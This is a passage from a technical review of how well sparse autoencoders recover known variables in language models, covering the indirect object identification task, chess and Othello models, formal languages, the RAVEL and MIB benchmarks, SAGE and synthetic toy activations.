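The second new task does require separation, and it also uses autoencoders trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues wrote short stories in which a child loves one kind of animal and one sport, ending with the words "really loved both". They used a small model with four layers and 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "both", the model can continue with either the animal or the sport, so its activation should represent the two together.

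To measure each attribute separately, they compared the logits of the six animals only with each other, and did the same for the nine sports. The correct animal had the highest logit on 75.9% of the 1,000 prompts, and the correct sport on 85.5%. They then replaced the last layer's activation at "both" with one from a story with a different animal. The new animal had the highest logit among the animals 77.1% of the time, and the accuracy for the sport hardly changed.

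A supervised dictionary computed from conditional means came close to this. After an edit to the animal, the new animal came first 73% of the time, and the original sport still came first 82.8% of the time. The two attributes can therefore be edited separately with one vector each.

The TopK autoencoders explained a good share of the variance in the activations, and edits made with them left the other attribute nearly intact, but exchanging two, four, six or even eight latents didn't achieve the full effect of the supervised edit. These autoencoders had 8,192 or 16,384 latents, of which 32 or 64 were active, and were trained on the same TinyStories text as the model.

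This experiment is a useful check on the TopK results from IOI, because the TopK design alone wasn't enough for success. The autoencoders differed from the successful ones in two ways: they were trained on general text, and they had at least ten times as many active latents. When 32 latents are active, an edit that removes four and adds four replaces only an eighth of them. A sparser autoencoder trained on the same stories might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training data or the higher L0 was the problem. Explaining a good share of the variance also didn't guarantee that a small edit would be effective.

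### A version with held-out prompts

More recent work uses a version of the test that removes one of its most generous features, the freedom to choose different latents for every prompt. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies edits to IOI and to subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "is" and "are". Here, too, an edit gives some latents the strengths they had on a second prompt, called the donor:

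ĥ′ = ĥ + λ Σ (zⱼ(donor) − zⱼ(original)) dⱼ

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of the original activation, zⱼ is a latent's strength, dⱼ is its direction and λ scales the edit. The procedure builds one set of latents, adding at each step the latent that most increases the share of successful edits on 256 prompts. The final test uses prompts with different templates and words, so a set of latents that works only for particular names or sentences should fail.

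This design differs from Makelov and colleagues' in two other ways. It chooses latents by their effect on the model's answer, so it does not require the edit closest to the target activation to be the most effective. It also edits the autoencoder's reconstruction, whereas Makelov and colleagues edit the original activation, which preserves the reconstruction error. They tried using reconstructions in their search but got worse results.

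The controls help explain why an edit succeeds or fails. Edits with random sets of latents show how much the selection procedure can achieve with arbitrary candidates. Copying a prompt's own latent strengths back into it only replaces the activation with its reconstruction, so any change in the answer comes from reconstruction error. Replacing the full activation with the donor's shows how much an edit at that location could achieve.

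Two further controls replace either the first principal component alone (the direction in which the activations vary most) or everything except that component. These controls matter because a few very large values can dominate an activation's variance. An autoencoder could then explain most of the variance by reproducing those values, even if the information about the name lay elsewhere.

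## What individual latents represent in the indirect object identification circuit

An edit can succeed with latents that nobody can explain, so Makelov and colleagues also examined what each latent represents. They compared the prompts that activate each latent with sets of prompts that share a name or the order of the names. Many latents matched one of these sets well. But at one attention head, the autoencoders found hardly any latents for a name that the head uses, and they split the order of the names across many latents.

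### Scoring an interpretation

Let F be the set of prompts on which a latent is active, and A the set of prompts with some property, such as having Mary as the indirect object. With |A ∩ F| for the number of prompts in both sets,

precision = |A ∩ F| / |F|

recall = |A ∩ F| / |A|

The F1 score, which combines the two, then simplifies to

F1 = 2|A ∩ F| / (|A| + |F|)

Only simple properties count as interpretations, because a latent's own set F would always score 1. The candidates include the order of the names, a particular name in a particular role, that name together with its position, a name anywhere in the sentence, and the gender usually associated with the subject's name. For the keys and values of the name movers, the candidates are instead the current name, its position and its gender. The model computes these activations at the first two names, before it reaches the repeated one,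 so they cannot yet encode which name is the subject and which is the indirect object.

A latent may also represent several names. Suppose a latent is active exactly when the indirect object is Mary, Alex or Anna, and all names are equally common. For Mary alone, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.5. For the union of the three names its F1 score is 1, and adding a fourth name lowers it to 0.86. The procedure therefore ranks the names by their individual F1 scores, computes the score for the union of the top k names for each k from 1 to 10, and keeps the union with the highest score. For autoencoders trained on web text, Makelov and colleagues allowed up to 30 names in the May 2024 version.

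In most of their evaluations, they call a latent interpretable if its best F1 score is at least 0.8. An F1 score of α guarantees that precision and recall are both at least α/(2 − α), which is 0.67 for α = 0.8. The threshold has to be high because a useless latent can score well on a common property. If the two orders are equally common, a latent that is active on every prompt has precision 0.5 and recall 1 for either order, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. The same latent would score only 0.09 for a union of ten names out of 216.

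Makelov and colleagues name two weaknesses of the measure. It ignores how strongly a latent is active, so a latent that is weakly active on every prompt and strongly active only for Mary gets a very low score for Mary. The score is also close to the lower of precision and recall when the two are far apart. Their example is a latent with precision 0.5 and recall 0.02:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.52 ≈ 0.04

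This latent is quite informative about whether Mary is the indirect object. Mary is the indirect object in half of the prompts where it is active, compared with one in 216 overall. A latent that covers only a small part of a property can therefore get a low score despite being related to it.

### What the latents matched

Both the task SAEs and the full-distribution SAEs contained many latents with scores above 0.8. Only some of the full-distribution latents were active on IOI prompts, and their number varied widely between heads, but those with clear interpretations were similar to the task SAEs' latents. This result is more favorable to general training data than the results of the editing tests. Makelov and colleagues describe these experiments as exploratory and mainly conclude that the latents have a wide variety of interpretations.

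The interpretations fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. Duplicate-token heads had latents for the subject's name. Latents for the order of the names appeared along the position signal's route through the circuit, in the induction heads' outputs, the S-Inhibition heads' values and outputs, and the name movers' queries. The name movers' values and outputs had latents for particular indirect objects.

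Some details about individual heads were new. Almost all the latents in the first-layer duplicate-token heads were for the subject's name, while the third-layer head also had latents for position. L7H3, an S-Inhibition head, was the only head with a significant number of gender latents. This gives little support to the idea that the whole circuit represents names as a gender plus a correction, although at most tokens the subject's was the only gender on the list of candidates. In the name movers, most latents in the values were for names, while the keys had latents for positions and for names at particular positions. This suggests that these heads avoid the subject by matching its position, which the query carries, against the keys, and that the value supplies the name to copy.

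To see whether the labels hold outside the task, Makelov and colleagues looked at web text that strongly activated some of the latents in the name movers. The best interpretation of one latent in the output of L9H9 was a set of 23 names, with an F1 score of 0.86. They describe it as a latent for names beginning with "E". On web text it was active just before words beginning with "E", apparently because such a word had occurred earlier, and it raised the logits of these words. So a latent that looks like an arbitrary list of names on IOI prompts may have a simpler description in general text. The "E" description is loose, since only 12 of the 23 names begin with "E" and the others include Keith, Paige and Aaron. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is anecdotal.

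### Keeping and removing the interpretable latents

A high F1 score shows only that a latent's activity correlates with a property of the prompt. But when Makelov and colleagues kept or removed the interpretable latents as a group, those with scores of at least 0.6 often accounted for much of the model's performance on the task.

The result is encouraging, but a threshold of 0.6 is low. It guarantees only that precision and recall are at least 0.43 each, and a latent that is active on every prompt passes it with a score of 0.67 for the order. The interpretable group may therefore include latents whose labels explain little about them. A latent that is active on every prompt would fail a threshold of 0.7, which may partly explain why exchanging the name movers' interpretable latents changed the model's answer much less often at that threshold.

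Restricting edits to latents with high F1 scores for the relevant attribute made the edits slightly less effective with the vanilla task SAEs and reduced their effectiveness more with the Gated and TopK ones. Part of this loss comes from how the latents are selected, not from unclear meanings. An edit guided by F1 scores must follow one fixed ranking of latents for each attribute value, while the unrestricted search can choose the best latents for each prompt.

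### Occlusion in the queries of L10H0

Interpretable latents can make an activation look simpler than it is. The name movers' queries seemed to contain only latents for the order, but the supervised vectors had shown that they also carry the subject's name. The clearest case is L10H0, the name mover that holds back attention from both names. Its query represents both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5, yet the task SAEs consistently found latents for individual indirect objects and very few for individual subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

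To rule out a poor choice of settings, they trained autoencoders on these queries with up to 8,192 latents, L1 coefficients that differed by a factor of 100, and up to 6,000 passes through the data. They used 100,000 prompts, which is more than there are combinations of the two names and their order. The table gives the share of names for which at least one latent reached an F1 score of 0.5.

| L1 coefficient | IO names, 1,024 latents | IO names, 8,192 latents | S names, 1,024 latents | S names, 8,192 latents |
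|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

No setting gave more than 22 latents for subjects, which may be why editing the subject's name with the first task SAEs seemed to fail in the name movers' queries.

The supervised vectors for indirect objects in these queries are slightly longer than those for subjects, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was a cause. The training loss magnifies differences in length. Each time it is active, a latent with the right direction for a vector of length r lowers the loss by (r − λ/2)², if r > λ/2. With λ = 1, the reduction is 6.25 for a vector of length 3 and 4 for one of length 2.5, so a 20% longer vector gives a 56% larger reduction.

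That matters less here because latents were not scarce. A dictionary needs only 434 latents for both sets of names and the order, and this one had 8,192, so there was room for the subjects as well.

A more direct test was to shorten the IO vectors inside the activations. For a prompt whose indirect object is Mary, the new activation is

a_α = a − α io_Mary

with α between 0 and 1. They trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.2 on these altered activations. As α increased, the autoencoders found fewer indirect objects and more subjects. The intervention doesn't shorten or lengthen the S vectors, so their length alone can't explain why the autoencoders had missed them. The longer IO vectors must have been getting in the way, unless rescaling the altered activations before training, as was usual for the task SAEs, made the S vectors longer again.

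The experiment is good evidence that the relative size of the two attributes matters. It is weaker evidence that the small natural difference is enough to hide one of them. To test this, Makelov and colleagues built artificial activations by adding two random vectors, one from each of two sets:

a = uᵢ + vⱼ

They scaled the sets so that their average lengths matched those of the IO and S vectors in L10H0. At an F1 threshold of 0.9, autoencoders easily found one latent for each of the longer vectors and had more difficulty with the shorter ones. At lower thresholds the gap shrank and eventually disappeared.

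In the real queries, by contrast, the gap was very large even at a threshold of 0.5. The toy model reproduces only a much milder effect, in which the latents for shorter vectors exist but are less accurate, so something else about the real activations probably contributes to occlusion. Real name vectors may resemble one another in ways that random vectors don't, which would make a name harder to separate from the rest of the query.

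Unlike absorption, occlusion can occur between features that don't imply each other, such as the two names here, which are almost independent. A researcher who relied on the list of interpretable latents would conclude that L10H0's query contains the indirect object and not the subject, although both affect the model's answer.

### Over-splitting of the order

The same queries also contain the order of the names. Two latents should be enough to represent this order, but the task SAEs robustly divided it among ten or more. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same order. The sets mostly didn't overlap, and Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in the divisions. They call this over-splitting. It happened even though the autoencoders could have used these latents for other attributes, such as the missing subjects.

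F1 scores are a poor guide to latents of this kind. Suppose ten latents divide the prompts equally, with five latents for each order. Each has perfect precision for its order but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33. A latent active on every prompt, which contains no information about the order, scores 0.67. An edit based on F1 scores could therefore exchange the wrong latents, while a search that doesn't use the labels could remove the one active latent and add one for the opposite order. For the same reason, a count of interpretable latents can miss an attribute that the dictionary represents quite precisely.

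Overfitting to the training prompts would be a simple explanation for these divisions. Makelov and colleagues tested it by comparing autoencoders trained from different random seeds and on different sets of prompts. The latents for name order were more similar than chance in both comparisons, so overfitting is unlikely to be the only cause. But this similarity doesn't establish that the divisions are real, because all latents for the ABB order should point partly along the vector for ABB. That would make them somewhat similar even if each autoencoder divided the prompts arbitrarily.

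#### Two clusters and a thousand latents

A second toy model shows that an autoencoder can prefer to split an attribute that really has only two values. Each activation has 100 dimensions and consists of a vector μ of length 2, with a random sign, plus noise:

a = ±μ + noise

The noise has variance 1 in every dimension, and the two clusters are far enough apart that the sign can be recovered more than 95% of the time. The ideal dictionary has two latents, one along μ and the other along −μ. Autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained with only two latents reliably learned approximately this solution for L1 coefficients between 1 and 3.

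With more latents available, the ideal pair no longer has the lowest loss. The average squared length of an activation is 104, and noise accounts for 100 of that. The pair can reproduce only what lies along μ, so at least 99 of the 104 remains as error. A comparison dictionary has 1,000 latents, each pointing at a random point drawn from the same two clusters. A new activation lies, by chance, fairly close to the directions of a few of these latents, which can then reproduce some of its noise as well as its cluster.

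This random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best version of the ideal pair at every penalty compared, up to the point where the ideal latents were active on fewer than 2% of the activations. Overfitting can't explain this advantage, because the construction doesn't use the training sample and the comparison estimates each dictionary's loss with unlimited data. Trained autoencoders with many latents also learned solutions with many active latents.

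The model shows that the usual loss can favor splitting, but it exaggerates the incentive. In the model, nearly all of the squared length is unstructured noise, whereas much of the variation in L10H0's query comes from the names. The model also covers only autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Limiting the autoencoder to one active latent, for example, would change the comparison.

### A failure or a different description

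Makelov and colleagues write that over-splitting "does not necessarily mean that the SAE failed". The order of the names may not be part of the sparsest accurate description of the model's internal states. On this view, researchers chose this attribute because people find it natural, and the autoencoder found finer distinctions that describe the activations better.

The toy model weakens this defence. The two-valued attribute is by construction the only structure in its data, but there too the description with the lowest loss omits it. A split dictionary can therefore have a lower loss and still describe noise. For the real model, there is also independent evidence that the order is a meaningful unit. Edits with the supervised order vectors usually had the same effect as real activations, and the vectors interacted inside L10H0 as the circuit predicts.

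This evidence doesn't rule out finer distinctions. Each supervised vector is an average over all prompts with the same order, so it loses any differences among those prompts. The vectors could work well for the IOI task and still leave out something the query represents.

A follow-up analysis compared the latents' directions with the supervised vectors, using the vanilla and Gated task SAEs chosen for editing. The cosine similarities were substantial for the indirect object but not very high for the order. A failure to isolate the order would explain the latter result, but so would latents that each combine the order with another distinction the model represents. For example, a latent that is the sum of the order vector and an equally long perpendicular vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the order vector, even though it contains that vector in full.

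The Gated autoencoders were better at editing than the vanilla ones, although their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors. Similarity to those vectors is therefore not a reliable measure of usefulness, and the supervised dictionary may be missing some structure. But the Gated edits also removed more of the reconstruction than the supervised edits did, as would happen if the Gated latents encoded unrelated information along with the order and the edits replaced both.

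On balance, the autoencoders failed to give the order its own latent, which anyone who wanted to read or change the order would need. Whether they found something else of value depends on what the pieces do. If the pieces reflect distinctions the model uses, swapping one for another with the same order should affect the head's attention or the model's predictions in a consistent way. If they only divide up noise, the swap should make little systematic difference.

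## Other tasks with known variables: board games, facts and small constructed models

The IOI results come from one task in one small model, so the autoencoders' mixed record could be due to the task as much as the method. Researchers have run similar tests on other tasks where they could list in advance variables that a model ought to represent, such as the pieces on a game board or the country a city is in. Most of these tests use autoencoders trained on general data. Many of them have latents that track the variables, but changing those latents usually works less well than changing directions found using labeled data, and often no better than changing ordinary neurons.

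A variable that seems natural to people may not be one the model computes with. This objection applies to all these tests, as it does to the order of the names in the IOI task. Makelov and colleagues addressed it by taking their attributes from a circuit. Others run causal experiments, or generate the training data or even the network itself from known rules.

### Othello and chess

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two eight-layer transformers with 512-dimensional activations. One was trained on 20 million randomly generated Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. Both models receive only a list of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier researchers had trained linear probes that could recover the board position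 from either model's activations.

The known variables are statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 64 × 12 = 768 of them, one for each square and type of piece, and Othello has 64 × 2 = 128. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, and scored them in two ways. Coverage looks for a single latent that matches each property:

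coverage = average over properties of (the best F1 score of any latent)

A latent counts as active when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum strength, so weak activity does not necessarily lower its score. The second measure, board reconstruction, allows several latents to represent a property together. It uses 1,000 games to find all the latents that detect the property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that the property is present whenever any of these latents is active, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board.

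| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best autoencoder, random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders captured most of the board, but rarely with one latent per piece. Many latents detected combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision for each piece but low recall, which lowers coverage without hurting reconstruction. The over-split latents for the order of the names in the IOI task had the same pattern. The chess figures are uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage on what appears to be the same test, without explaining the difference.

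The random-weight model is a useful control for the strategic properties that Karvonen and colleagues also tested in chess. An autoencoder trained on its activations had a reconstruction score of 0.95 for whether the player still had a queen, almost the same as the 0.97 for the trained model. This property correlates with how far the game has progressed, so a high score doesn't require a model that has learned chess. Reconstruction scores for forks and pins, two common tactics, were zero with random weights and only 0.13 and 0.20 with the trained model. But linear probes also did poorly on these, at 0.68 and 0.67. The chess model may not represent forks and pins linearly at all, in which case the low reconstruction scores don't reflect a flaw in the autoencoder.

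The choice of variables can strongly affect how well a dictionary scores, as the colours of the pieces show. In both games, the models linearly represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for white and black pieces failed in chess, although a person would naturally describe the board that way. A dictionary that matched the model perfectly could therefore score badly against a list of white and black pieces. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using only activations from just before White's move, when the white pieces always belong to the player about to move.

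Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual scores, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. The usual curve of loss recovered against L0 was still useful, because both new measures were highest near its bend, where a few active latents already recover most of the loss.

Coverage and board reconstruction are both correlational. Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether changing a latent for a knight on f3 changes which moves the model predicts to be legal.

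### Latents without effects in formal languages

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, did make such changes. They generated text from three sets of grammatical rules: Dyck-2 (correctly matched brackets of two types), Expr (arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands) and a small fragment of English. For each language they trained a transformer with two blocks and 128-dimensional activations. Over 99% of the strings these models generated were valid. The autoencoders had 128 to 1,024 latents and reconstructed the output of the first block.

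The grammar determines which variables a model is likely to need. In Expr, a model has to track how many more expressions are needed to complete the sequence. The count starts at one. A digit lowers it by one, and a two-operand operator raises it by one because it replaces one needed expression with two. Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. They also found latents for the depth of nested brackets in Dyck-2 and for each part of speech in English.

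They then clamped these latents, holding each at a fixed value while the model generated text. If the counting latent controlled the model's behaviour, setting it to its maximum should make the model stop after one more expression. In the four examples they list, the sequences needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many whether they clamped the latent to its maximum, zero or minus its maximum. Clamping a latent for adjectives had almost no effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how often the output was grammatical.

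These latents would score well on a measure such as coverage, but they are useless for control. Menon and colleagues describe the counting latent as merely correlational. This is probably right about that latent, but the model may still use the count, because other latents could carry the same information and clamping one would leave them intact. Changing all the count-related latents together would have been a better test of whether the model uses the count.

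Results also depended heavily on how the autoencoders were trained. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how often it still generated valid strings. With TopK autoencoders and no normalization, the strings were valid 49% of the time for Dyck-2, 99.9% for Expr and 92% for English. Normalizing both the input and the reconstruction reduced all three figures to below 1%. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty usually did much worse than TopK ones, and their best average in any language was 33%. These figures average over all the dictionary sizes and sparsity settings tried, so they may include some hopeless configurations. Menon and colleagues propose adding a causal term to the training loss to encourage latents that affect the output, and report promising preliminary results.

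The formal languages only partly answer the objection about natural variables, because the model learned its own way of continuing the text that the grammar produced. Menon and colleagues argue that generating valid Expr sequences without some kind of counter would be convoluted, which makes a counter likely. But the model could have a counter without having a separate variable for "exactly one more".

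### Changing a city's country but not its continent

The variables in RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, are facts about an entity, such as a city's country, continent and language. A method has to find the part of the activation that carries one fact. Changing that part must change the model's answer about that fact without changing its answers about the others.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used the test for countries and continents. If the original city is Toronto and the second city is Tokyo, changing the country should make the model complete "Toronto is a city in the country of" with "Japan", but the model should still place Toronto in North America.

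1. Run the model on both cities and encode the activations at the city's token.
2. Give every latent i a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and mix the two sets of strengths:

zᵢ′ = (1 − mᵢ) zᵢ(Toronto) + mᵢ zᵢ(Tokyo)

3. Decode the result, run the rest of the model, and train the mask to give the right answers to both questions. During training, a temperature setting gradually pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, so that the final mask takes each latent entirely from one city.
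4. On test pairs, average the accuracy for the fact that should change and the fact that should stay. This average is the disentangle score.

The same procedure works for neurons, with a mask over the 768 numbers in the activation. As an upper reference point, Chaudhary and Geiger used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the labels to learn how to rotate the activation space so that some of the new axes encode the country and others encode the continent.

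GPT-2 Small knows few such facts, so 40 cities remained after they put five examples in the prompt and excluded cities with names longer than one token. These make 1,600 pairs for each fact, and they used 70% for training and 20% for testing. The table gives results for edits to the country. "Facts kept" is how often the model still answered correctly when given the unedited reconstruction.

| Units changed | Layer 1: score | Layer 1: facts kept | Layer 5: score | Layer 5: facts kept |
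|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAS directions | 94 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| OpenAI's TopK autoencoder | 73 | 95 | 70 | 88 |
| Bloom's standard autoencoder | 43 | 56 | 64 | 77 |
| End-to-end autoencoder | 54 | 67 | 44 | 83 |
| End-to-end, with later-layer terms | 59 | 1 | 44 | 84 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only the TopK autoencoder competes with neurons and that none of the autoencoders come near DAS. In layer 1, the TopK autoencoder's country edits gave the right new country 95% of the time but preserved the continent only 51% of the time. Its continent edits preserved the country 97% of the time but gave the right continent only 49% of the time. We would expect these results if the country edits replaced both facts, the continent edits replaced neither, and about half of the pairs were on the same continent. The neuron results show the same pattern,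 with masks that selected 89% of the neurons for the country and only 12% for the continent. Scores in the low 70s may therefore reflect almost no separation between the two facts.

Some of the lower scores probably reflect poor reconstruction rather than mixed latents. But in layer 5, the end-to-end autoencoder with later-layer terms kept 84% of the facts, compared with 77% for Bloom's, and still did much worse on the disentangle score.

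The DAS result directly counters the objection about natural variables, since it suggests that a linear method can change the country and the continent separately. But with only 40 cities in a 768-dimensional space, a method that uses labels could separate almost any grouping. The test pairs also used the same cities as the training pairs. The 94% score is therefore only moderate evidence that the model itself represents these facts in separate subspaces.

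### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended this kind of test to larger models and more tasks. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables. The second track includes sparse autoencoders and starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses.

For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. To compute 17 + 25, it would set a carry variable to 1 because 7 + 5 is more than 9. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a method has found the carry variable, copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is how often the edited model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

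The other tasks work the same way. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. They change the position, the letters or both, so that editing each variable should give a different answer. They tested simple questions about the colours of objects, the easier questions from ARC, a school science test, and RAVEL.

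They used publicly available autoencoders, trained on general text, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each variable, they learned a mask to choose the latents, and they did the same with neurons and principal components. Each table cell gives the average accuracy over layers, in percent, first for Gemma and then for Llama.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Latents | Whole activation |
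|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer position, colour questions | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 52 / 53 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| Answer position, ARC | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 64 / 72 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 63 / 62 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| Country of a city | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 47 / 48 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Carry in addition | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 37 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |

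The latents did worse than neurons in every comparison, by 6 to 14 percentage points on the multiple-choice tasks and by 1 to 4 on RAVEL. On RAVEL, the latents slightly outperformed principal components for every fact in both models. Mueller and colleagues call the latents the worst option apart from swapping the whole activation, which is too harsh for RAVEL.

Learning a mask over thousands of latents might require more data than learning one over neurons. The colour task has only about 100 training examples, so a shortage of data could explain part of the gap there. But the gap was similar on ARC, which has far more questions. Mueller and colleagues didn't search exhaustively for good training settings, so some of these scores could improve.

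DAS also helps identify which variables are fair to use. It did well on the continent variable, so the latents' lower score there counts against them. On the carry variable, every method scored at chance for Gemma, and even DAS reached only 54% for Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it nonlinearly. An autoencoder can't be expected to find the variable in the first case, and in the second it would fail because its linear assumption is wrong.

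The second possibility became more important later in 2025, when other researchers submitted methods to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions or networks with several layers substantially improved the search for causal variables, so DAS is not the upper limit. However, a flexible map trained on labels can do some of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model already had the variable in a usable form.

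#### The indirect object task without autoencoders

MIB also includes the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, but its published comparison there has no result for autoencoders. The comparison aims to separate the position and name signals in the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads. Mueller and colleagues fitted a linear formula like the one Wang and colleagues used for these signals. After each edit, they measured how far the model's logit difference was from the formula's prediction.

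The mean squared errors for the position and the name were 2.20 and 2.08 with DAS, 2.22 and 2.35 with neurons, and 2.45 and 2.82 with edits to whole heads. An error of 2.2 corresponds to about 1.5 logits, which is large when the normal logit difference on the task is around 3.5. The two signals can be partly separated, but these results neither confirm nor contradict what Makelov and colleagues found about autoencoders on this task.

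### Deriving reference dictionaries automatically

A supervised dictionary of the kind used for IOI normally requires a circuit that someone has already traced. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tried to remove this requirement. They still label the attributes of each prompt, but search automatically for the places where the model uses them. For each attribute, they take 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in its value, and estimate the effect of patching every connection between attention heads:

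change in logit difference ≈ (e* − e) · (gradient of the logit difference with respect to e)

Here e is the activation passed along the connection on one prompt, and e* on the other. This method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from a few runs of the model instead of one run per connection. Venhoff and colleagues then checked groups of the highest-scoring connections by mean ablation. At the places they kept, they computed a supervised dictionary using least squares on 10,000 prompts.

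The other difficulty is that the public autoencoders mostly reconstruct the residual stream, while the test requires editing the outputs of single heads. SAGE encodes the whole residual stream, keeps the active latents whose directions align best with the head's output, and calculates new strengths for them by least squares. This avoids training a separate autoencoder for every head, but it changes what the test measures. Because the new strengths don't come from the encoder, the result depends on the dictionary and the selection rule as well as the autoencoder's own description of the activation.

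On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both sufficiency and necessity, and its edits succeeded more than 90% of the time. Venhoff and colleagues measured sufficiency relative to mean ablation, so these scores don't have the baseline problem of the original test. Two public autoencoders, with 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did much worse. With these, even 16 edits aimed at changing the subject or the order of the names had little effect. The full-distribution autoencoders of Makelov and colleagues had shown similar weaknesses, even though the two tests used different autoencoders and different places in the model.

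Venhoff and colleagues also tested an induction task, in which the model has to continue a repeated pattern of names. On Gemma 2 2B, edits with the supervised dictionary succeeded more than 80% of the time. With autoencoders, 16 edits raised the success rate for one group of connections from 0% to between 40% and 50%. After two edits, an autoencoder with 65,000 latents reached 25%, compared with about 5% for one with 16,000. Larger dictionaries generally did better, as they did in the board-game tests.

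SAGE automates finding the locations, but researchers still choose the attributes. As with the original IOI dictionary, high scores don't show that these attributes are the only good choice. The data are also narrow, with just ten names and three sentence templates for IOI. Gemma 2 2B is a small model, so the results are limited evidence that the method would work on the largest models.

### Transformers with a built-in algorithm

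The most direct answer to the objection about natural variables is to build the algorithm into the network. The Tracr compiler converts a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know what each part computes. But compiled weights may look quite unlike those that training produces. As a compromise, researchers can build semi-synthetic models by training a transformer while forcing it to implement a known circuit.

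*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 semi-synthetic transformers, some based on circuits from Tracr. It used them to compare circuit-finding methods, scoring the results against the true circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained another model of this kind for the IOI task and used it for the same purpose.

Their results show why a known answer is useful. On the real GPT-2 Small, patching each connection in turn scored best on their measure of how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. On the semi-synthetic model, the same method identified the true connections less well than random circuits did, scoring 0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Even so, the ranking on the real model would not have revealed this failure.

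The models in *InterpBench* are very small, and each implements only one algorithm, whereas a language model carries out many subtasks at once. The paper argues that they are still a useful worst-case test, because a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. This reasoning is plausible for circuit discovery but less convincing for sparse autoencoders, which are designed for activations with many more features than dimensions. A model that implements one short algorithm may have few enough variables for each to have its own dimensions, and then the neurons would already be the right units. An autoencoder could do badly on such a model and still be useful where features overlap, or do well without having to separate overlapping features.

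## Synthetic activations with known features

A model that implements one short algorithm may have too few variables to need superposition. Researchers can get around this by leaving out the network. An activation is only a vector, so they can generate one directly from features of their own choice:

1. Draw a random direction of length 1 for each feature, with more features than dimensions.
2. For each sample, switch on a few features at random and give each a strength.
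3. Multiply each active direction by its strength and add up the results. The sum is the activation.
4. Train an autoencoder on many such sums and count how many of the true directions appear in its dictionary.

Researchers build each synthetic activation x as a weighted sum of known features, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, so they can compare a dictionary with those features directly.

### Early tests with toy data

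Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, tested a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty in this way. It measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over the features. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3, even with a dictionary several times larger than necessary, although the researchers had thought it might reconstruct the data well without finding them. With a weaker penalty, the reconstruction error was still low but recovery was poor.

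The toy data had only twice as many features as dimensions. When the Conjecture team trained autoencoders on a small language model, dictionaries of different sizes agreed much less than they had on the toy data. The team listed the toy data's small amount of superposition as one possible reason. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the language-model autoencoders were undertrained.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

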